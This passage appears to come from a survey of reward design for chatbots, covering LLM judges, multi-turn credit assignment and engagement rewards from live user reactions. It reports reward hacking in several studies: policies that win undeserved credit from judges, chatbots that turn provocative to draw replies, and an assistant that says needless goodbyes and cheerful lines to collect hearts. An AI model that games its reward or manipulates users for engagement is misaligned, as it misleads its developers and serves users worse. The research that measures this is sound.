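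Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

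A stronger judge greatly reduced the exploitation but didn't end it. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the stronger one, though both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred things the answer never said, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

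A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can be easier to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained policies on mathematics problems with LLM judges that compared each answer with the correct one. One judge, R1-Distill-Verifier, was made by training another of the judges further for this task. It was more accurate than the original on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone opening bracket as a correct answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the original in one.

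Lyu and colleagues explain this by a trick's exposure, which is how often the policy tries it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. They trained on 256 answers per step. If 2% of the answers are a meaningless opening such as "Thought process:", and the judge accepts 61% of those, the policy gets about three undeserved rewards per step. In all 12 main runs in which a policy exploited the judge, it first exploited the trick that had the highest exposure at the start. The trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

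Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so a trick that fools the judge gets the largest advantage when honest attempts fail. In a group of eight, an accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one the judge accepts, and about 0.5 if it is one of six.

The policies rarely produced these tricks on their own, so the team had trained them to do so beforehand. Conversation may be riskier because chatbots constantly offer reassurance and ask follow-up questions, whereas they almost never reply with a lone bracket. If the same calculation applies, a judge that slightly overrates such common replies gives the policy an easy way to raise its reward from the start of training.

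Even a judge that applied every criterion correctly would miss whatever the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three models compare the original medical model with the one trained using the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

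The rubrics are a likely explanation for the panel's preference for the original model. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% went to being correct or avoiding a fault, probably because it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. During training, the answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The panel's own biases could also have played a part, but a general preference for long answers can't be the reason, because the original model's answers were shorter.

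## Rewarding single turns, whole conversations and the decision to stop

The judges in most of these experiments scored one reply at a time, straight away, so their scores couldn't reflect how a reply affected what the other person said next.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short speech for Friday without saying whether the occasion is a wedding or a retirement party. The chatbot can write a speech right away or ask which it is. A judge that reads only the first reply gives the speech 0.7 out of 1, because it is fluent and complete, and the question 0.3, because it contains no speech. Training on those scores teaches the chatbot to guess. Suppose instead that the whole conversation earns 1 if the speech suits the occasion, minus 0.1 if it takes an extra turn. If the two occasions are equally likely, guessing is worth at most 0.5. If the chatbot gets the speech right 90% of the time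 once it knows the occasion, asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Human raters have the same difficulty. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, point out that a rater can't tell whether it is better for the chatbot to answer or ask a question without seeing how the user replies and how the chatbot uses the reply.

Scoring only the finished conversation avoids this mistake but makes it hard to tell which turn earned the score, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose the chatbot handles the request four times, scoring 1 for a suitable speech and 0 otherwise, and sometimes compliments the user along the way.

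| First move | Compliment | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| Asks | No | 0 | −1 |
| Guesses | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| Guesses | No | 0 | −1 |

If every turn receives the advantage of its whole conversation, the question gets +1 once and −1 once, which cancel out, while the compliment gets +1 both times. Training on this group of conversations therefore teaches the chatbot to give compliments but not whether to ask the question. Over thousands of conversations, chance differences would average out and the question would score higher, but long conversations are expensive to collect and contain many irrelevant moves that receive the same advantage as the useful ones.

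### Comparing whole conversations

Shani and colleagues train on preferences between two complete conversations that start from the same situation. They look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this doesn't assume that each conversation has a fixed score that explains every choice.

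To credit individual turns, they define $Q(x, y)$ as the probability that a conversation will be preferred to a fresh one by the same policy, given that the system says $y$ at point $x$ and then carries on as usual. A KL penalty lowers this value. The policy then changes according to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)^{\alpha\eta}\, \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta}\, e^{\eta Q(x,y)},$$

where $\mu$ is the reference model, $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Leaving that penalty aside, with $\eta = 1$, a reply that leads to a 60% chance of winning gains about 10% in probability relative to one that leads to a 50% chance. The researchers proved that the exact version of this procedure converges to the unbeaten policy for the objective with the KL penalty. In practice, a second network estimates the chance of winning at each turn, and the training program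 credits each reply according to how the conversation then turns out compared with that estimate.

Their main test was a simulated lesson. The student might learn best through discussion and become anxious during lectures, but the teacher doesn't know this at the start. Gemini Ultra, a large language model, wrote example lessons and chose between pairs of them. The team trained smaller models to play the teacher and student. They compared three ways of training the teacher: preferences between single replies, a reward model for whole conversations, and their own method.

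In comparisons judged by Gemini, lessons from the paper's method with a 3-billion-parameter teacher model beat those from single-reply training more than 90% of the time and those from the whole-conversation reward model 86% of the time. With a 770-million-parameter teacher, both figures were just over 70%. For this smaller teacher, the whole-conversation reward model beat single-reply training only 55% of the time, so scoring complete conversations was not enough to produce a large gain.

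The team told the judge of single replies to consider their effect on the whole conversation, but this evidently didn't solve the problem. In another version, the team continued the conversation from each of two replies and compared the endings, which worked no better than asking the judge. One reason they suggest is that these comparisons reflect how the policy behaved when the team collected them, so they become outdated as the policy changes.

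No people took part, and Gemini supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts. The instructions to Gemini also defined a good lesson by qualities other than the student's understanding of the topic, such as enthusiasm and encouraging questions, so the results don't show that the students learned more. In a second simulation, where a car dealer tried to get a high price, training on preferences gave an average reward of 58.6, about the same as the 58.4 from training on the price itself.

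### Looking a few turns ahead

A more direct way to credit a reply is to simulate what happens after it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply $m_j$ by the expected quality of the conversation it leads to:

$$\text{MR}(m_j \mid h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h_j, m_j, f \mid g)\big].$$

Here $h_j$ is the conversation so far, $g$ is the user's goal and $f$ is a possible continuation. The quality $R^*$ combines a task score, a length penalty of at most 1, and an LLM judge's rating from 0 to 1 for qualities such as engagement.

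The training program takes a conversation, samples several replies, and uses GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user for a few turns after each one. It then scores the resulting conversations and averages the scores for each reply. The team used these averages as rewards in reinforcement learning and to pick better and worse replies for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one without a separate reward model.

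In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B, immediately writes code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The trained model first asks what the user wants. The code scored higher on immediate helpfulness. Both replies scored zero on the task alone, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question earned a much higher reward when the score included the next two or three turns, because the user's answers led to working code. In tests on document writing, looking one to three turns ahead worked better than scoring only the immediate reply, and two turns offered a good balance between results and computation.

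The table compares the original model, the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions, and a version trained by DPO in simulated conversations.

| Measure, with simulated users | Original | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document's similarity to the intended one (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
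| Interactivity when writing documents, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Interactivity rose far more than task performance. The rise in interactivity is weak evidence of a better conversation because the reward included an LLM judge's rating of much the same thing.

The test with people is more informative. Wu and colleagues asked 201 people to write a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Of those who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original. The trained model's users also finished 10.4% faster than people with the original and 15.6% faster than those with the prompted model, so the extra questions apparently saved time overall. But some said the trained model asked them to repeat information they had already given.

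These results seem to conflict with the later study by Suh and colleagues, in which training with a role-playing user made no detectable difference to people doing the same kinds of writing. The two studies used different models and rewards, and had people judge the results in different ways. Wu's participants rated the finished document and the whole interaction. Suh's participants chose between two replies at every turn, which could undervalue a question that helps only later in the conversation.

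The trained model also asks questions when it doesn't need to. Wu and colleagues tested it, without further training, on questions labelled as ambiguous or clear. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. If failing to ask is as bad as asking needlessly, then on these figures the trained model does better only when more than about a third of users' questions are ambiguous.

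### Learning the value of a reply from old conversations

Simulated futures are only as good as the simulated user. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, avoid simulating the future during training by learning from conversations that have already finished. Their method, IterPO, turns multi-turn training into a series of single-turn problems:

1. Put the current policy into use and record complete conversations with their outcomes.
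2. Label each reply with the reward that followed it, shrunk by a discount factor for every turn in between.
3. Train a model to predict these labels from the conversation so far and the reply. This gives an estimate of $Q(s, a)$, the long-term value of reply $a$ at point $s$.
4. Run ordinary single-turn GRPO with this estimate as the reward, then put the new policy into use and repeat.

Suppose a negotiation ends after five turns in a deal worth 0.8, and the discount factor is 0.9. The last reply gets the label 0.8, the third gets 0.65 and the first 0.52. Even a useless compliment in that negotiation gets a high label. But the model learns from hundreds of negotiations, and if compliments don't affect the outcomes, it should learn to give them no extra value. This averaging solves the credit problem before the policy changes.

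Jiang and colleagues show why improving single replies can improve the whole conversation. If the new policy's replies have at least as high an average $Q$ as the old policy's at every point, then using the new policy throughout earns at least as much reward as using the old one. This guarantee requires correct values of $Q$, but in practice $Q$ is a learned reward model, which may be wrong about replies that rarely appear in the recorded conversations. Collecting new conversations after each round corrects some of these errors, but the policy can still exploit the remaining ones within a round. Researchers have also seen reward hacking in multi-turn counselling training.

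The team tested the method on six negotiation games, with copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model on both sides. Each of four rounds produced 400 conversations. The table shows the average discounted reward in new scenarios. The single-turn method credited each reply only with its immediate reward.

| Game | Original | Single-turn GRPO | Best other method | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
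| Dividing money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Project with five issues | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

IterPO scored highest in five games. Single-turn training did almost as well in the sale game, where price was the only issue, but fell further behind in the job offer and five-issue project games, where an early concession could bring a better deal later. In the camping supplies game, the highest-scoring method treated an agent's messages as good if the conversation ended in agreement and bad otherwise.

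IterPO's policies reached agreement in fewer turns, which alone would raise the discounted reward, but their deals were also worth more before discounting in all six games. In some games the policies learned to concede issues that mattered little to them in exchange for gains on issues that mattered more. Both negotiators in these experiments were language models, though the team describes using the method with real customers and measuring purchases in successive A/B tests.

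### Fine-tuning on scored conversations

Mukherjee and colleagues use an even simpler method. They record conversations once, score each one, and train the model to imitate them in proportion to their scores:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}\Big[r(\tau) \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy that produced the recordings. This differs from the usual policy gradient because the model doesn't hold new conversations as it improves.

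The usual way to estimate a new policy's reward from old recordings is to weight each conversation by $u$, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. These ratios can become huge, so the method replaces $u$ with $1 + \log u$, which is never larger than $u$. As long as rewards aren't negative, the resulting estimate is never too high, and maximising it amounts to the weighted imitation above. The gap between $u$ and $1 + \log u$ is zero at $u = 1$ and grows as the policy changes. At $u = 3$, for example, $1 + \log u$ is only about 2.1.

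A second version, SWiFt, first subtracts the task's average score from each conversation's score and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. The model then learns to avoid conversations that scored below average, but the guarantee no longer holds because some rewards are negative. Both versions credit every turn in a conversation equally, so both need many recordings to distinguish a useful question from a compliment.

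The experiments used 500 tasks from each of six question sets. A language model gave answers over three turns, and the reward was GPT-4o's score for the whole conversation, from 0 to 10. In tests where the model also wrote out its reasoning, accuracy rose sharply, but GPT-4o's scores didn't always rise.

| Question set | Correct: original, SWiFt | GPT-4o's score: original, SWiFt |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 37.7%, 79.9% | 6.47, 7.19 |
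| MMLU (many subjects) | 27.7%, 70.3% | 5.87, 5.59 |
| CoSQL (database queries) | 20.0%, 65.0% | 5.65, 4.87 |

On the database questions, the reward fell clearly while accuracy more than tripled. This is the reverse of reward hacking, but it also means GPT-4o's score was a poor guide to accuracy. The untrained model may have written good explanations without stating its final answer in the form the accuracy check expected, which would make the gain in accuracy look larger than it was.

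The experiments also provide little evidence about clarifying questions, even though the method was meant to teach them. The "user" followed a fixed script that asked for a solution, encouraged the model to think harder, and then requested a final answer, so even a useful question would have gone unanswered.

Because the number of turns was fixed at three, the model also couldn't choose when to stop. If it could, its choice would depend on Mukherjee and colleagues' penalty, which multiplies the reward by $\gamma$ for each question. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is 50% with no questions, 75% after one, 85% after two and 88% after three. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected rewards are 0.50, 0.68, 0.69 and 0.64, so the best policy asks two questions. With $\gamma = 0.8$ it asks one, and with $\gamma = 0.6$ it asks none. The best policy stops when another question would improve the chance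 of a correct answer by too little to offset the extra factor of $\gamma$.

### A robot that learned three ways of speaking

Designers can also reward the way a conversation ends. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) put a 28-centimetre robot beside the floor map in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. It gave directions and chatted with passers-by. At the start of each encounter it chose one of six styles, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers.

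The team ran the learning process separately with three rewards, each worth 1 or 0:

- **Rating:** the visitor rated the conversation at least 6 out of 7.
- **Closure:** the conversation ended with a farewell or thanks.
- **Continuation:** the visitor and the robot each spoke at least twice.

Visitors entered the ratings on a tablet. For the other two rewards, three of the researchers watched by video and decided by majority vote.

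The robot learned by Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among a few options with uncertain success rates. It first tried each style a few times. Before every later encounter, it randomly drew a plausible success rate for each style, based on that style's results so far, and used the style with the highest draw. It therefore used successful styles often while still occasionally trying those it had tested little.

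The table gives each style's success rate, with the number of encounters in brackets.

| Style | Rating | Closure | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 40.9% (44) | 33.3% (96) | 59.6% (198) |
| Slow, detailed | 48.7% (39) | 0% (9) | 25.0% (8) |
| Normal, concise | 63.3% (98) | 39.2% (148) | 55.6% (99) |
| Normal, detailed | 60.8% (240) | 36.2% (105) | 50.0% (18) |
| Fast, concise | 37.5% (16) | 38.6% (114) | 44.4% (27) |
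| Fast, detailed | 55.8% (43) | 0% (8) | 59.8% (117) |

With ratings as the reward, the robot mostly spoke at normal speed and gave detailed answers about two-thirds of the time. With closure as the reward, it gave concise answers about three-quarters of the time. With continuation as the reward, it favoured slow, concise speech but also often spoke fast and in detail, which it rarely did under the closure reward. Song and colleagues suggest that long answers open up new topics and so make it harder to end the conversation neatly. A closure reward could also encourage premature goodbyes, since it doesn't depend on whether the visitor got what they came for.

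The differences between rewards may be smaller than they look. Slow, detailed speech and fast, detailed speech both failed to produce a farewell in their first five tries, so the robot hardly used them again. In 450 other encounters, where the robot didn't learn and used all six styles about equally, these two styles reached closure 29% and 47% of the time. The two fast styles also came first and second on all three measures there, so the choice of reward would have made little difference to the speed the robot chose. The team didn't treat these encounters as a fair comparison because most took place on holidays, when the visitors were different. The robot did settle on different styles under different rewards, but some of that could be due to early luck or to who happened to be in the mall.

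### Several rewards for one voice

A spoken reply can make sense and still sound wrong. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Arora, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds separate sets of preferences for four qualities. An LLM judge scores the meaning, and a filter marks down repetitive text. An automatic estimator scores how natural the audio sounds, a speech recogniser checks whether the words are intelligible, and another network compares the emotion in the voice with that of a real person's reply.

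They trained the system by DPO. For a better reply $y^+$ and a worse reply $y^-$ to the same conversation $h$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid h)}\right]\right).$$

The loss falls as the system raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, measured against the reference model. For the audio and emotion rewards, both replies in a pair had the same words, so the system could learn only from how they sounded.

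| Measure | Before | Trained for this quality alone | Trained for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning (judge's score out of 10) | 6.18 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Natural sound (higher is better) | 2.16 | 3.06 | 2.85 |
| Words misrecognised | 6.1% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Emotion (average rank, lower is better) | 2.29 | 1.98 | 3.00 |

Each reward improved the quality it measured. Training with all four rewards together kept most of those gains and made the words even clearer, but it left the emotional match worse than before any of this training. Arora and colleagues suspect that the judge of meaning gave higher scores to safe, generic replies, which leave less room for expression. The main results report each single-reward system only on its own measure, so they don't show how the other three qualities changed. People didn't rate the conversations, and the measures of sound and emotion came from the same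 kinds of automatic tools as the rewards.

Credit assignment also matters within a single spoken turn. A full-duplex system can listen while it talks, so it has to decide from moment to moment whether to start, continue or stop. Arora and colleagues applied one preference to each whole utterance and spread it over the utterance's short blocks of speech. With this training, the judge's score for a full-duplex system barely changed, from 5.95 to 6.00. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single score for a whole sequence is too coarse to credit such decisions. Its method instead rewards specific events: starting to speak at the right time, making brief listening sounds such as "mm-hm" at suitable points, and giving way when the user interrupts.

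### When to join a group

In a group, a system also has to decide whether to speak at all, since the others can carry on without it. Learned policies for this are still rare, and many facilitators follow written instructions. For example, the facilitator in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) helps people agree on how to divide charitable donations. It is prompted to speak only when it detects a listed problem, such as low participation or a drift off topic.

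Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026), in *When2Speak*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to choose between speaking and silence after each message. Their reward was

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{timing}} + R_{\text{type}} - \lambda R_{\text{necessity}}.$$

The first term rewards the correct choice. The second gives partial credit for speaking slightly too early, and the third rewards a suitable kind of contribution, such as correcting a fact. The last is an extra penalty for interrupting when the group doesn't need help.

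| Version of the 8-billion-parameter model | Missed chances to help | Spoke when it should have stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13% | 73% |
| Trained on examples | 52% | 4% |
| Then trained by reinforcement learning | 19% | 23% |

The last row is less of an improvement than it might seem, because only about 14 of every 100 turns in the dataset call for a contribution. At that rate, the model trained on examples would make about 7 useful contributions and 4 unwanted ones per 100 turns, and after reinforcement learning it would make about 11 useful ones and 20 unwanted ones.

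The penalty for interruptions should have discouraged this, but raising its weight from 0.25 to 1 made little difference. The likely cause is the choice of training examples. When the researchers drew examples at random, most called for silence, and the policy quickly learned never to speak. They fixed this by choosing examples so that half called for speech, but the policy then trained in an environment where speech was needed unusually often.

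A language model wrote all the group conversations and decided when the assistant should speak, so the "correct" moments may not be the ones people would choose. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier benchmarks, which usually allow only one correct moment per conversation and often use synthetic chats. The paper uses participants' own judgements of timing instead.

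GUIDE, a facilitator for groups of three, learns from real discussions without reinforcement learning in the usual sense. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and revised a written playbook of rules instead. They started with 432 discussions, negotiations and charity decisions guided by facilitators with expert-written prompts. One model drew lessons from some of these conversations, the participants' feedback and the outcomes, and another edited the playbook. An LLM judge then compared how the facilitator would act under the new and old playbooks at the same point in a conversation.

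GUIDE assigns credit to individual rules. The facilitator names the rules behind each decision, and the system uses the judge's explanation to mark each one as helpful, harmful or neutral, so a bad decision doesn't count equally against every rule that contributed to it. Rules that repeatedly do harm are removed from the playbook.

On held-out conversations, the judge preferred GUIDE's decisions to those of the expert prompts 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers then tested GUIDE in 462 live conversations. People felt more comfortable speaking and reported less friction than in the original 432, and groups were about as productive. GUIDE also spoke 24.7% less often and used 29.0% fewer words. The participants' ratings are stronger evidence than the 61.4%, because that figure comes from the same judge that guided the learning. But the researchers ran the two studies one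 after the other instead of randomly assigning groups to a facilitator, so differences between the participants could explain part of the improvement.

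## Rewards from live users' reactions

People leave evidence of what they think of a chatbot when they answer it, close the app, ask for a different reply, press a thumbs-up button, or come back the next day. Companies log millions of these reactions, and several have used them as rewards.

Live reactions are appealing as rewards because they come from the system's actual users, so nobody has to write a formula for a good reply or simulate a user. But a reaction is still only a proxy for the quality of a reply. Someone who puts a heart on a reply may have had a problem solved, or may just be saying a friendly goodbye.

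### From a logged reaction to a new policy

As with annotators' ratings, developers usually train a reward model to predict the reactions. The process has four steps:

1. Record each reply, the conversation before it, and whether the user reacted ($y = 1$) or not ($y = 0$).
2. Train a reward model to predict the probability $p$ of a reaction.
3. Train the policy to write replies with a high $p$, or have it write several and send the one with the highest.
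4. Run an A/B test to see whether users of the new version really react more often.

In the second step, the reward model typically minimises

$$-\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big].$$

If the model predicts a 10% chance of a reaction, the loss is 2.3 when the user reacts and 0.11 when the user doesn't. Predicting high probabilities therefore lowers the average loss only where reactions are common.

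A live user normally sees one reply, so the log doesn't show how that user would have reacted to another. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much this matters using a public dataset of people's choices between two replies. They randomly deleted one reply from each pair and labelled the other as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the pairs. Real logs are probably harder to learn from, because a cheerful user may give hearts to replies that another user would ignore.

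The A/B test shows whether the reward model predicts users' reactions correctly, but not whether the chosen reaction is a good measure of conversation quality. If users of the new version give more hearts, the model predicted hearts correctly, but the conversations may be no better.

### Longer conversations at Chai

Chai is an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, argue that such chatbots exist to entertain, so long conversations and returning users are direct signs of quality.

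The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and a small reward model chose which one to send. The chatbot's parameters didn't change, so this is selection rather than reinforcement learning. Conversations became 51% longer with a reward model trained on 12 million logged replies to predict whether the user would continue. The largest increase in any test was about 70%.

The team then compared three reward models over 30 days. The table shows the change relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. Retention is the share of new users who were still active on day 30.

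| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that produced the longest conversations produced the smallest gain in retention. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the order of the first two is reasonably clear. Conversation length was therefore a poor guide even to the company's own commercial goal. People may stay in a conversation that gives them no reason to return, while asking for a different reply is a fairly direct complaint.

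Explicit ratings helped less. Users gave the top score to 84% of the replies they rated, and predicting top scores lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error. Other features of the app also affected conversation length. When the researchers delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) examined how such rewards affect a chatbot's replies. They trained reward models for several user reactions on 3.1 million logged replies from Meta's BlenderBot chatbot, then used each model to choose among 20 possible replies. Crowd workers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and an LLM judge checked for unwanted behaviour.

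| Reaction the reward model predicted | Wins minus losses against the original | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user sounds joyful and writes at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for any response made the chatbot more controversial and less friendly, and readers didn't like it any better. Pang and colleagues suspect that some of these messages provoke the user into replying again. Selecting for joy halved the controversial replies. The team didn't deploy the new versions, so the study doesn't show whether provocation would have kept people talking.

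### Meta's "Love" reactions

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose assistant, can press and hold a reply to add a heart, called a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. Han and colleagues chose this reaction partly because it is correlated with retention. When the share of a new user's first-day replies that received hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds. The comparison accounts for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but people who already like it may be more likely both to give hearts and to return, so the correlation doesn't show that eliciting more hearts would make users more likely to return.

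The team trained a reward model on a million logged replies. They raised the share of replies with Love reactions to 10%, since the natural rate would have given only about a thousand. They then tested the model on ten versions of the assistant, none of them trained directly on Love reactions. For each version, they averaged the predicted chance of a Love reaction over the same 10,000 prompts and compared it with the change in Love reactions during a live A/B test. The correlation was 0.95.

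The reward model therefore makes good forecasts for ordinary updates, but, as with other judges, this doesn't show how reliable it will be once a policy is trained against it.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions. All three had a KL penalty, and all three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward and 0.3 to a safety reward. Each version answered about a million live prompts.

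| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted Love reactions | – | +18% | +33% |
| Live Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users gave more hearts in the live test. The gains were smaller than predicted, but the differences were within the margins of error, so the policy doesn't seem to have succeeded mainly by exploiting errors in the reward model. Hearts were still rare, at about 1,000 per million prompts for the baseline, 1,100 at the lower weight and 1,280 at the higher one. The 95% interval for the gain at the lower weight runs from about 1% to 19%. This interval assumes that prompts are independent, but one person can send many, so the true uncertainty is larger and that gain is less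 certain than the 28% gain at the higher weight.

The team reports that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so its scores have no fixed zero. If the scores follow that formula, a difference of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time, and a difference of 0.25 means about 56%. The loss at the higher weight is noticeable, but smaller than readers might infer from "16% less helpful".

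### How much the goodbyes explain

At the higher weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the assistant answered each message with some form of "Bye! Take care". In another example, the user greeted the assistant, and a high-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting.

The policy produced more friendly endings because they had attracted hearts in the training data. People often used the heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Both versions trained for Love reactions also ended their replies with a follow-up question only about half as often as the baseline did.

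Rough arithmetic, which is not in the study, suggests that the goodbyes themselves contributed little to the 28% gain. The higher weight added 2.8 − 0.72 = 2.08 goodbyes per 100 messages. Suppose each replaced an average message and was twice as likely to be loved. Then

$$\text{increase in Love reactions} \approx 2.08\% \times (2 - 1) \approx 2\%,$$

or about 2 of the 28 points. If the replaced messages would never have received a heart, the figure would rise to about 4 points. Both estimates are probably generous, because they assume that users love an unnecessary goodbye as often as one that comes naturally.

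Han and colleagues think the main change was in tone. A sentiment classifier rated the new versions' replies as more positive, and the team found them more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. When a user expressed thanks, for example, the baseline wished them a wonderful day, while a higher-scoring reply wished them a day full of "joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies had not become longer, so length does not explain the increase.

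The drop in follow-up questions may also have contributed, as may farewells without the word "bye". The study doesn't report how often people love a reply that ends in a question, so their share of the gain is unknown.

The repeated goodbyes are clearly reward hacking, but the change of tone is harder to classify. Users may like a warmer assistant, in which case the reward captured a preference that the expert annotators had undervalued. They may also give hearts to warm replies that help them less. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so it did little to discourage replies that were pleasant but wrong.

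Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, but by their figures, most of the change in behaviour had already happened at the lower one. The share of messages with "bye" had nearly tripled and follow-up questions had halved. The repetition that makes the problem obvious in the transcripts had not yet appeared.

### How CharacterFlywheel measures engagement

Another Meta team built chatbots for user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions based on Llama 3.1, eight of which they released after the public launch in July 2024. The goal was engagement, which they measured in week-long A/B tests as breadth and depth:

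$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{Y}_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}.$$

For user $i$, $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of days on which they used the chatbots, $S_i$ is their total amount of use, such as the number of messages sent, and $A_i$ is 1 if they used the chatbots at all. Breadth therefore measures how regularly people use the chatbots, and depth measures the amount of use among those who used them at all.

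Depth can fall even when nobody uses the chatbots less. Suppose 10 of 100 users send 20 messages each, so depth is 20. A new version keeps all of them and attracts 10 more people who send 4 messages each. The total rises from 200 messages to 240 but depth drops to 12, so the two measures have to be read together.

Neither measure can train a policy directly, because each describes a group of users over a week rather than a single reply. The team therefore used two kinds of reward model. Preference models learned from trained annotators' choices of the more engaging of two replies. User-signal models learned from live behaviour and predicted, for example, whether someone would continue within ten minutes or press thumbs-up.

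The preference models supplied the main reward for reinforcement learning. The user-signal models had a smaller role in rejection sampling, in which a language model writes several replies and developers use the best-scoring one as a training example. CharacterFlywheel trained for engagement mainly through annotators' opinions of what is engaging, and used users' live behaviour to check the result.

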